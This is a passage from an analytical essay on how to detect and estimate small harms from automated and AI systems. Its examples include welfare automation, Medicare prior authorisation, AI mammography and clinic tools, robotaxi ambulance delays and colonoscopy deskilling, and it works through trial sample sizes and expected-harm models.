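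One year after automation, enrolment was 15% lower for food aid, 24% lower for cash support and 4% lower for Medicaid. Among people who were receiving all three when the system arrived, enrolment over the next three years fell by 11.5% for cash support and 4.2% for food aid, but hardly at all for Medicaid. These people dealt with the same call centres for all three programmes, but they had to prove that they still qualified most often for cash support and least often for Medicaid. More frequent paperwork therefore seems to have led to larger falls in enrolment.

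The method assumes that enrolment in both groups of counties would have followed the same trend without IBM. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, so the recession could have affected them differently. However, enrolment and unemployment had each followed parallel trends in the two groups for years beforehand. *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, Wu's earlier presentation of the project, also reports similar trends in both groups for programmes that IBM did not handle, such as Social Security and Medicare.

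A more serious limitation is that whole regions switched at once, so the 59 counties are not independent tests. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the short-term losses in food aid and cash support remained statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the loss in Medicaid was no longer significant. They also estimate that Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the state dropped the system. That would be an important finding about how long the effects of friction can last, but it is less certain than the initial falls in the other two programmes.

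Lost enrolment is not necessarily harm, because some of the people who dropped out may not have qualified. Indiana's officials had wanted the new system partly to prevent fraud. But the people who left food aid in the automated counties had lower past incomes and higher rates of disability than those who left elsewhere, the opposite of what good screening would produce. People who newly enrolled, however, were poorer than before, so the added effort seems to have deterred applicants with less need. An average across everyone on food aid would have hidden the loss of needier recipients, because it suggested that the programme was reaching slightly needier people overall.

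Even when we know that someone lost a benefit they needed, we don't know what happened to their health. According to a court complaint that Wu and Meyer cite, one woman lost Medicaid and then food aid because she had missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer. This plausibly made her last months worse, but the enrolment records can't show by how much, or how many other people had similar experiences. Wu's presentation lists effects on health, homelessness and children's later incomes as next steps.

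### Delays and missing procedures under WISeR

WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted advance approval, also applies only in some states. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October. Over the first six months, epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by about 15% in the six pilot states relative to other states, and other targeted procedures fell by about 20%. Procedures that did not need approval did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

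The true effect on Medicare patients may be larger, because the data also include people with other kinds of insurance. If half of the patients were subject to WISeR and nothing changed for the rest, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among those subject to it. But Levin-Scherz notes that the pilot states had chronically high rates of these procedures, so any other effort to discourage overuse could also have had more effect there.

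The fall does not show how many patients went without treatment permanently. If reviewers had approved every request but added a month to each wait, procedures due in June would have moved to July, and the six-month total would have fallen by a sixth, or about 17%, with no cancellations. Delay can't explain the whole fall, because reviewers also denied some requests. EFF, the digital-rights group that sued for Medicare's records, found that two of the companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. A count over the following year would help separate cancelled procedures from postponed ones.

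Several records do measure delay directly:

| Where | Deadline or earlier time | Time under WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, early February | 3 days for a first decision | 459 cases waiting, some for 23 days |
| University of Washington's hospitals, April | 1 to 3 days for an answer | 15 to 20 days on average |
| 16 hospitals in Washington State, April | About 2 weeks for a procedure | 4 to 8 weeks |
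| One request in a status report that EFF obtained | 3 days for an answer | 83 days without an answer |

The New Jersey figures are hard to dispute because, as Hanson reports, they come from a letter in which the Medicare agency confronted its own contractor. The contractor took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. The Washington figures appear in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the hospitals that supplied the figures have to do the extra paperwork. The earlier time of one to three days is also questionable because it exactly matches the agency's deadlines under WISeR, and most of these procedures needed no advance approval before January.

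Still, there is strong evidence that many patients waited weeks longer, at least in the first few months. All of these records date from the troubled launch, so they may be a poor guide to waits today. An agency spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the agency would act against companies that failed to meet its requirements, and that it had no evidence of inappropriate denials at the time.

Evidence about health is much thinner. Cantwell's office describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain whose doctor recommended a steroid injection in February. The injection was denied in early March and approved at the end of the month, more than seven weeks after the initial application. In the meantime, Edgerly could not drive or leave the house. He has been able to walk again since the injection.

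This case is easier to interpret than a blocked ambulance, because the delay lasted weeks and the patient survived and could describe it. Back pain can improve on its own, so we can't be sure that an earlier injection would have worked as well, but the delay probably caused Edgerly several weeks of avoidable pain. Doctors in Ohio described similar cases on a feedback form, including patients who cried while waiting for spinal procedures. These accounts make it very likely that WISeR prolonged some people's pain, but we can't tell from them how many people it affected this way, or how many others avoided an injection that wouldn't have helped them.

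To find out, researchers would need to compare patients' health in the pilot states and elsewhere, as Neprash and Barnett did for the number of procedures. Opioid prescriptions would be a good place to start. The head of one Washington hospital group worries that patients who can't get injections will turn to addictive painkillers. If many are doing so, prescriptions should have risen faster in the six states than elsewhere.

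Most procedures in the pilot treat pain or long-term conditions, so even large delays might have little effect on deaths. That could change if the programme grows. EFF found a June 2025 planning document that discusses adding services that sometimes need urgent approval, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

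## Randomised experiments and the sample sizes they need

Natural experiments depend on events outside researchers' control, and those events often change more than the delay. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a service, so the sickest patients are as likely to end up in one group as in the other. This removes confounding by indication. But the groups will still differ a little by chance, and those differences can easily hide an effect of 0.1 percentage points.

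### How many patients a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For two equal groups with risks p₁ and p₂, these conventions give:

Patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

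The bracketed term reflects how much the number of deaths varies by chance. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the trial to detect it 80% of the time. For the invented delay, the bracketed term is about 0.096 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so each group needs about 750,000 patients.

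| Change in the risk of death | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5.0% to 5.05% | 3,000,000 |
| 5.0% to 5.1% | 750,000 |
| 5.0% to 5.2% | 190,000 |
| 5.0% to 6.0% | 8,200 |
| 5.0% to 10.0% | 430 |

Because the formula squares the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients.

A trial with 100,000 patients, split evenly between two groups, would be very large by medical standards but would have only an 11% chance of detecting the harm from the delay. Suppose 2,500 patients die in the group without the delay and 2,550 in the group with it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.37 percentage points, so the researchers would report no significant difference. The data would still be consistent with 370 extra deaths per 100,000 patients, nearly four times the true harm, but a company might cite the result as evidence that the delay is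 safe.

Researchers can use a smaller sample if they study the patients for whom delay matters most. If an extra minute lowers survival after cardiac arrest from 10% to 9%, they need about 13,500 patients per group. Each group would still be three times the size of the entire Taipei study, and the trial would not measure harm to other patients.

No ethics committee should approve a trial that deliberately delays 750,000 patients, because researchers would expect it to kill 750 of them. A committee could approve a trial of a remedy, in which a city tries to remove the delay at randomly chosen places or times. Where even that is impossible, natural experiments are the main alternative.

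### Non-inferiority margins

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is at most a certain margin worse than the old one. Researchers choose the margin in advance, and the new method passes only if the confidence interval excludes any harm larger than that margin.

Suppose a hospital tests a triage tool with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, where 5.0% of patients normally die. If the tool makes no difference, about 30,000 patients per group would give it an 80% chance of passing. But a pass would leave open the possibility of almost 500 extra deaths per 100,000 patients. A tool that caused the 100 deaths in the invented example would pass about six times in ten. To rule out that much harm, the hospital would again need about 750,000 patients per group. This design requires the hospital to state how much harm it will tolerate, but it doesn't make small harms easier to exclude.

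The harm a trial tolerates can be large. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance* describes a British trial of 5,000 women who had been treated for breast cancer, with a margin of three percentage points for survival. According to The ASCO Post's *Annual vs Less Frequent Mammographic Surveillance in Breast Cancer Patients*, five-year breast cancer survival was 98.1% with annual scans and 98.3% with fewer. Since only 1.9% of the annual group died of the disease, a loss of nearly three points would have more than doubled these deaths and still fallen within the margin. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a loss of about 0.6 points, or 600 extra deaths per 100,000 women over five years, so the trial ruled out losses well below the margin.

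A system can also be judged "non-inferior" despite a real disadvantage. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system met a 5% margin for specificity, the share of women without cancer whom a reader correctly clears. Yet it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader, or about 1,000 more recalls per 100,000 women. It also found about 180 more cancers, so the extra recalls may well be worthwhile, but anyone deciding whether to use the system needs to know both the extra recalls and the extra cancers found.

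### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. If a single reader missed slightly more cancers than two would, no radiologist would notice, but more women across the country would get a late diagnosis.

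Deaths would have been the ideal outcome to measure, but they are rare and take years to accumulate. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* describes an earlier British trial designed to follow 195,000 women for ten years, so that it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in breast cancer deaths. A similar trial of AI might end long after hospitals had replaced the software.

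Gommers and colleagues instead counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some are tumours that radiologists missed, and others are fast-growing tumours that appeared after screening. Counting interval cancers is a better test than counting cancers found at screening, because screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

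The trial randomised 105,934 women. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93). The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI narrowly met the trial's non-inferiority criterion, because the interval excluded an increase of 20% or more.

| Per 100,000 women screened | Change in interval cancers with AI |
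|---|---|
| Largest benefit within the interval | 62 fewer |
| Best estimate | 21 fewer |
| Largest harm within the interval | 32 more |
| Harm allowed by the margin | 35 more |

If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this big would arise by chance about four times in ten. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless treated the 12% reduction as something the trial had shown, but added that its effectiveness still needed confirmation. This is the reverse of treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. To have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction this large, researchers would need about 590,000 women per group, more than ten times as many as they had.

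The evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancer is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, with no increase in false alarms. These percentages imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would have raised the share caught at screening to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and some might never have caused harm.

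AI probably did not make screening worse, and it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But ruling out a 5% increase in interval cancers would require a much larger trial.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri credits the tool and says that on any other day the child would have gone home.

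One caught error doesn't show how often the tool helps. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the tool. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

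These effects are large, but OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and helped analyse it. Clinicians with AI also wrote longer notes, and the doctors could judge only what was in the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A confidence interval that ignores similarities among patients of the same clinician runs from about 11 fewer such patients per 1,000 in the AI group to one more. Detecting a difference of this size would take about 24,000 patients per group, but Penda had answers from fewer than 8,000 in each. About 60% of patients had no outcome data, and those who felt worst may have been more or less likely to answer the phone.

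How patients feel is also an imperfect guide to the quality of their care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that people judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate trial at Penda from April to July 2025 with far more complete follow-up. The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI. The adjustment mattered because the groups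 were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the others.

The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only advises clinicians. With the same allowance for clustering, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 110,000 patients per group.

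Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the assistance "was safe", and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) repeats this. Later in the paper, however, they warn that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety, because the trial had no non-inferiority margin and was too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The confidence interval for the change in the odds runs from a 70% reduction to a 94% increase. A fairer conclusion would be that the trial found no sign of serious harm but could have missed a substantial increase.

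### Google's slower searches and Facebook's news feed

Online platforms can run experiments on a scale that few hospitals could match. In an experiment reported in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009), Google deliberately slowed search results for some users by amounts most people don't notice. An extra 200 milliseconds reduced daily searches per user by 0.29% over six weeks, and an extra 400 milliseconds reduced them by 0.59%.

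If the standard deviation of searches per user equals the average, a simple comparison needs about 4 million users per group to detect a 0.2% drop. Google can reduce that number by adjusting for how much each person searched before the experiment, but a hospital measuring deaths usually can't make a similar adjustment.

The effect also grew with time. With the 400-millisecond delay, searches were down 0.44% in the first three weeks and 0.74% in the next three. After Google removed the delay, the same people still searched 0.21% less over the following five weeks. A one-week test would have understated the loss. The loss may not have harmed anyone but Google, since people could have used another search engine or skipped searches they didn't need.

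In its best-known experiment, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some users saw from their friends for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) analysed 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size takes roughly 39,000 people per group. The researchers argued that even effects this small could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

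Many people objected that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The company relied on its general terms of use, and the journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern about consent. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, object that such experiments manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for users. An average change of one word per thousand can't show whether a few vulnerable users became much more distressed.

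Defenders pointed out that Facebook already selected what everyone saw, usually without measuring the emotional effects. That is a good argument for studying the feed, but the company could still have asked for volunteers or excluded children. Researchers can also study emotional influence without manipulating anyone. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rainfall as a natural experiment and found that rain in one city affected the emotional content of posts by residents' friends in dry cities.

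### Whether effects this small matter

A large enough experiment can make almost any difference statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the difference matters. Psychologists have debated how to judge whether it does. In *Small Effects*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow argue that most psychological phenomena have many causes, each with a small effect, so a publishing culture that demands large effects rewards inflated results and overlooks the effects most likely to be real. They also argue that small effects can matter when they accumulate over time or reach many people.

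Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, agree that researchers used to dismiss small effects too quickly, but worry that they now accept them too readily. They looked at 48 papers that cited the argument by Götz and co-authors. Of these, 31 used the citation to justify an effect's importance, and none of the 48 considered why the effect might be unimportant. An effect may fade as people get used to it, people may change their behaviour to counteract it, or mood may return to its usual level after a disturbance. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to state which of these mechanisms they expect and why, so that others can test the claim.

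In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) also ask for evidence rather than assertion, and add that "small" and "large" mean little outside a particular context.

The critics' demand is reasonable, and Google's experiment shows how to meet it. If people had got used to the delay, the loss of searches should have shrunk, but it grew for six weeks. Facebook's experiment lasted a week, so nobody knows whether the effect would have grown or disappeared. *Digital emotional regulation paradox* cites it as highlighting the "powerful influence" of curated content on users' emotions, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of one word in a thousand.

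Death from a delay is a simpler case because it is permanent, and a risk difference of 0.1 points already measures the outcome that matters. The critics' questions still apply when a city tries to predict next year's deaths from this year's estimate, because ambulance crews may learn to avoid streets where robotaxis often stop, or the fleet may grow until no clear streets are left.

### Trials when effects spread between people

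A simple trial assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, but this is often false. Anvari and colleagues cite an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, in which messages about voting also influenced the recipients' close friends. If some of those friends were in the comparison group, the difference between the groups would understate the total effect. Robotaxis are an extreme case, because researchers can't remove them from a street for one patient's ambulance and leave them there for the next.

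Researchers can instead randomise whole clusters, such as clinics or districts. This usually requires more people, because those in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. With m people in each cluster, the required number grows by a factor known as the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike people in the same cluster are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies that ρ is about 0.006. If the same correlation applied to districts with 10,000 patients each, the design effect would be about 57, and the trial of the invented delay would need 43 million patients per group. The correlation is usually lower in larger clusters, but a trial with many small clusters still needs far fewer patients than one with a few large clusters.

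Between 2009 and 2020, AgeX, a British trial run by the University of Oxford, randomised around 20,000 clusters containing 2.8 million women to test one additional breast screening before the usual starting age. The researchers expect only about 0.1 breast cancer deaths per cluster, so clustering barely reduces the trial's statistical power. A trial can reach this size when the intervention is only an invitation and researchers can use routine health records to track outcomes.

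In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually gets the new system, in random order. This suits an organisation that has decided to introduce a system everywhere but can't do it all at once. Indiana automated its welfare offices in three waves. If it had divided the counties into more groups and drawn their order at random, researchers would have had less reason to worry about differences between the counties. They would still have needed to adjust for the recession, since later months had both more automation and more unemployment.

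A time-switched trial, also called a switchback, alternates between two versions of a service in the same place, with hours or days assigned to each version at random. Each place is compared with itself, so permanent differences between places don't matter. The main danger is that effects carry over from one period to the next. Weeks after the delay had ended, Google's users were still searching less, so switching the delay on and off daily would have hidden part of the loss. Ambulance queues clear much faster, so researchers could deal with most of the carry-over by ignoring the first few hours after each switch.

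When a system changes constantly, a company can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version for months while everyone else gets the updates. Suppose ten updates each raise a risk of 5.0% by 0.1 points. Testing one update takes 750,000 people per group, but detecting the combined increase of 1 point takes about 8,200 per group. A holdout can't identify which updates raised the risk, and its members miss any improvements, including safety fixes. For chatbots, companies would also need information about users' lives outside the conversations.

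### Designs for robotaxis and hospital AI

A time-switched trial of a remedy would probably suit a robotaxi fleet best. On randomly chosen days, a company could keep its cars off the main routes to hospitals, and the city could compare ambulance travel times on those days and other days. If passengers switched to human-driven cars on those days, the comparison would show whether robotaxis delay ambulances more than the traffic they replace.

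Researchers need far smaller samples to detect a change in travel times than a change in deaths. If travel times have a standard deviation of four minutes, they need about 250 trips per group to detect an average delay of one minute, and about 9,000 to detect ten seconds. They would need somewhat more because trips on the same day share weather and traffic. The city would then have to estimate how many deaths the delays cause. It would also need to track rare failures separately, because a trial that did not include the day of San Francisco's power cut would have missed some of the worst delays of 2025.

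For hospital AI, the best design depends on how the system might do harm. Randomising clinicians works fairly well for studying errors, although clinicians without the AI can learn from colleagues who use it. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes among AI users had a "ripple effect" on those without access. This kind of learning makes the groups more alike and hides part of the AI's effect.

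Delay is a bigger problem for that design. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. If clinicians saw patients back to back, those with AI would see about 21% fewer patients in a shift. Everyone in the waiting room would wait longer, including patients who later saw a clinician without AI, so comparing the two groups would miss this harm. Agweyu and colleagues found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the problem may not be permanent. But a hospital worried about queues should randomise whole departments or sites, preferably in a stepped-wedge trial if it plans to use the system everywhere.

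Hospitals can also run the AI in the comparison group and record its advice without showing it to clinicians, as Penda did. Researchers can then leave out patients whom the system could not have affected. Suppose a tool gives bad advice about one patient in ten, raising those patients' risk of death from 5% to 6% and the overall death rate from 5.0% to 5.1%. A trial that compares only the patients who received that advice, or would have received it, needs about 8,200 of them per group. Finding them would take 82,000 patients per group, whereas a trial that compared all patients would need 750,000 per group.

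The shortcut fails if the tool also changes what happens before it gives advice. At Penda, the share of visits where the tool's initial response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. The patients who still triggered alerts were therefore no longer comparable with those in the other group.

Running a tool silently also raises an ethical problem. One patient in Penda's comparison group, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues judged that showing the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. A hospital that runs a tool silently should decide in advance which alerts are serious enough to show to a clinician anyway, even if that makes the trial less precise.

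## Models that turn delays and errors into expected harm

A trial with a few hundred ambulance trips could show how much time robotaxis cost, but no realistic trial could count the deaths that follow. To get that number, an analyst has to combine evidence from several sources in a chain:

Expected harm = exposures × chance of degradation × share of cases where it matters × change in risk × severity

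The exposures might be encounters with an ambulance. The other terms are how often the system makes the service worse, how many of the people affected have a condition for which worse service matters, how much their risk changes, and how bad the outcome is. Each term can come from a different kind of evidence, and an error in any of them directly affects the estimate.

### A calculation for robotaxis

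Live in the Future reports 50,000 weekly encounters with emergency vehicles in California, or 2.6 million a year. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 delays a crew by two minutes, and 2% of the delayed crews are heading to a cardiac arrest. The cars would then delay help for 5.2 cardiac arrest patients a year (2,600,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02).

With the Japanese multiplier of 0.89 per minute from Goto and colleagues, a two-minute delay multiplies the odds of intact survival by 0.79. If 10% of patients would otherwise survive intact, their odds fall from 0.111 to 0.088, a survival rate of about 8.1%. Across 5.2 patients, that loss of 1.9 percentage points comes to 0.1 fewer intact survivors a year, or one every ten years.

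Most of these inputs are guesses. The last two columns show the result when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

| Input | Value | Basis | Survivors lost a year if ten times lower | If ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters a year | 2.6 million | Company figure, reported second-hand | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Share that delay a crew | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Length of the delay | 2 minutes | Assumed | 0.01 | 0.46 |
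| Share that are cardiac arrests | 2% | Assumed | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Intact survival without the delay | 10% | Assumed | 0.01 | Impossible |
| Effect of each minute | Odds × 0.89 | Observational study, assumed causal | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Severity | 1 per lost survivor | Choice of unit | 0.01 | 1.0 |

A 20-minute delay does less than ten times the harm of a two-minute delay, because patients with a 10% chance of survival can't lose more than 10 percentage points.

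A tenfold range is too wide for some inputs. In Japan, intact survival ranged from 1.6% among patients whom no bystander helped to 15.8% among those whom a bystander shocked with a defibrillator. Those rates would give losses of 0.02 and 0.15 survivors a year. A tenfold range may be too narrow for the share of encounters that delay a crew. If the cars failed in one encounter in a hundred, which Waymo's public assurances don't rule out, and each failure delayed a crew by two minutes, the loss would be 10 survivors a year.

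Reports from San Francisco's fire department offer a rough check on the model. The department has recently filed about 25 reports a year of robotaxis getting in its way. If half of California's encounters happen in the Bay Area, the model predicts about 130 delays a year there. Either the assumed rate is too high, crews report about one delay in five, or many of the delays happen outside the city.

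The most useful missing figure is therefore the time that crews lose per encounter. It would replace two guesses, because the harm from short delays depends almost entirely on the total minutes lost (520 a year in this example). Nobody would have to decide what counts as an obstruction. The cars' own sensors could probably supply much of this information.

The calculation also leaves out patients who are not in cardiac arrest. If the other 255 delays each involved a patient, and each minute of delay raised the patient's risk of death by 0.02 percentage points, these delays would add another 0.1 deaths a year. The Copenhagen study of ambulance response times could not have ruled out an effect that small, so the estimate for cardiac arrests may be half the total or less.

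### Delay and crashes on one scale

Robotaxi companies and researchers face a similar problem with crashes, because most collisions hurt nobody. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. This change in speed, known as delta-V, is one of the best predictors of injury when vehicles collide. An analyst can use it to estimate each collision's probability of serious injury, then add up the probabilities to get the expected number of serious injuries. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 gentle bumps, each with a 0.1% risk, add up to one expected serious injury, while ten violent collisions, each with a 20% risk, add up to two.

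Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers uses a cruder weighting that sorts crashes by their consequences. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

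The expected numbers come from police records in the same areas, adjusted for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. There were only three serious crashes, but even allowing for chance, the true reduction is very likely at least 85%.

The comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle runs into a stopped Waymo, but not an ambulance's wait behind one.

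The two harms can be compared only if they are measured in the same place. Waymo's figures for San Francisco and Los Angeles imply about 0.27 fewer serious crashes per million miles. If its cars drive 2 million miles a week in California, they prevent about 28 such crashes a year. That fits Waymo's earlier estimate that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days nationwide, or about 46 a year.

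Waymo does not estimate deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough. At the national average of 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths a year over the same distance in California. If the cars prevent 95% of those deaths too, they save about 1.3 lives a year, roughly 13 times the estimated number lost because cardiac arrest patients are reached late. Lives saved and lost would be equal if robotaxis delayed crews in one encounter in 760 instead of one in 10,000.

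Counting life-years would probably favour the robotaxis further, since cardiac arrest patients tend to be old (the median age in most of the Japanese groups was over 75). The 27 or so non-fatal serious crashes avoided each year also count as a benefit, and their weight depends on how many serious injuries are treated as equal to one death.

But the comparison assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. If half of Waymo's miles came from trips that nobody would otherwise have driven, human drivers would have had 29 serious crashes instead of 58, and the number prevented would fall from 55 to 26.

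### Whether crashes avoided can offset delays

Even with perfect estimates, a city may not be justified in subtracting one harm from the other, because the people who avoid crashes are mostly road users and those who wait longer for an ambulance are mostly old or ill.

A net figure is easiest to defend before anyone knows who will be hit by a car and who will collapse at home. Either could happen to almost any resident, so anyone whose total risk of dying falls because of robotaxis has a reason to accept them. Waymo makes a related argument against waiting for perfect technology, citing a model by the research institute RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

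This defence is weaker when the risks fall on different groups. Suppose a fleet in a city of one million prevents ten crash deaths a year and causes two deaths through delays. The average resident is safer. But if both delay deaths occur among 100,000 people with serious heart disease, who seldom go out and would have suffered only one of the ten crash deaths, their annual risk of death rises by 1 in 100,000, while everyone else's falls by the same amount. If only the net saving of eight lives were reported, the people with heart disease couldn't tell that their risk had risen.

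A net figure can help a city choose between allowing the fleet and banning it, but a company can usually reduce the delays while keeping its cars on the road. If better software or quicker remote staff would remove the delays without causing more crashes, the fleet would prevent the same number of crashes with or without the fix, so the company can't use the crashes avoided to justify leaving the delays in place. A city should therefore ask for separate estimates of the two harms, and which groups bear each, before anyone calculates a net total.

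### From missed growths to later cancers

Linking minor errors to harm often takes more steps, because the harm may appear years later. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a surrogate outcome for the cancers that colonoscopy prevents.

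*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI was then on for some days and off for others. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is deskilling, in which people get worse at a task because they rely on a machine.

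An estimate by Corley and co-authors (2014) can link this fall to cancer. They followed patients in California after 314,872 colonoscopies and counted 712 cancers that doctors diagnosed between six months and ten years later. For each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate, the risk of such a cancer was about 3% lower. A fall of six points would therefore multiply the risk by:

(1 ÷ 0.97)⁶ ≈ 1.20

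The overall rate in California was about 226 cancers per 100,000 colonoscopies, so a 20% increase means about 45 more. Allowing for chance in both estimates gives a range from about 8 to 90, and most of that width comes from the Polish study.

The range is valid only if every assumption behind it is correct, beginning with the assumption that AI caused the fall in detection. The later group of patients was younger and included more men, and the reason for the examination was not recorded in more than a third of cases. Adjusting for recorded differences made the effect slightly larger, with an odds multiplier of 0.69 instead of 0.73, so those differences don't explain it. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that unrecorded differences probably remain. It is also unclear whether every later patient examined without AI was randomly assigned to go without it.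 If staff could move patients who seemed likely to have growths to days with AI, doctors would have had fewer growths to find on the other days.

Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Shorter inspections could explain the fall without any loss of skill. Only 19 doctors took part, and their detection rates were already below the US target of 35% at the start, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

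Using Corley's estimate requires a different assumption, that a doctor whose detection rate drops by six points becomes like a doctor whose rate was always six points lower. Corley and co-authors compared doctors with one another. Doctors who find more adenomas may also be better at removing them completely, which would prevent cancers for reasons unrelated to detection.

The missed growths must also be as dangerous as those that good doctors in California found and poor doctors missed. They may not be, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was 0.062 per examination before AI and 0.063 after. If doctors missed only small growths that would never have caused trouble, there could be almost no extra cancers. But this evidence is also weak, because the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half in advanced adenomas.

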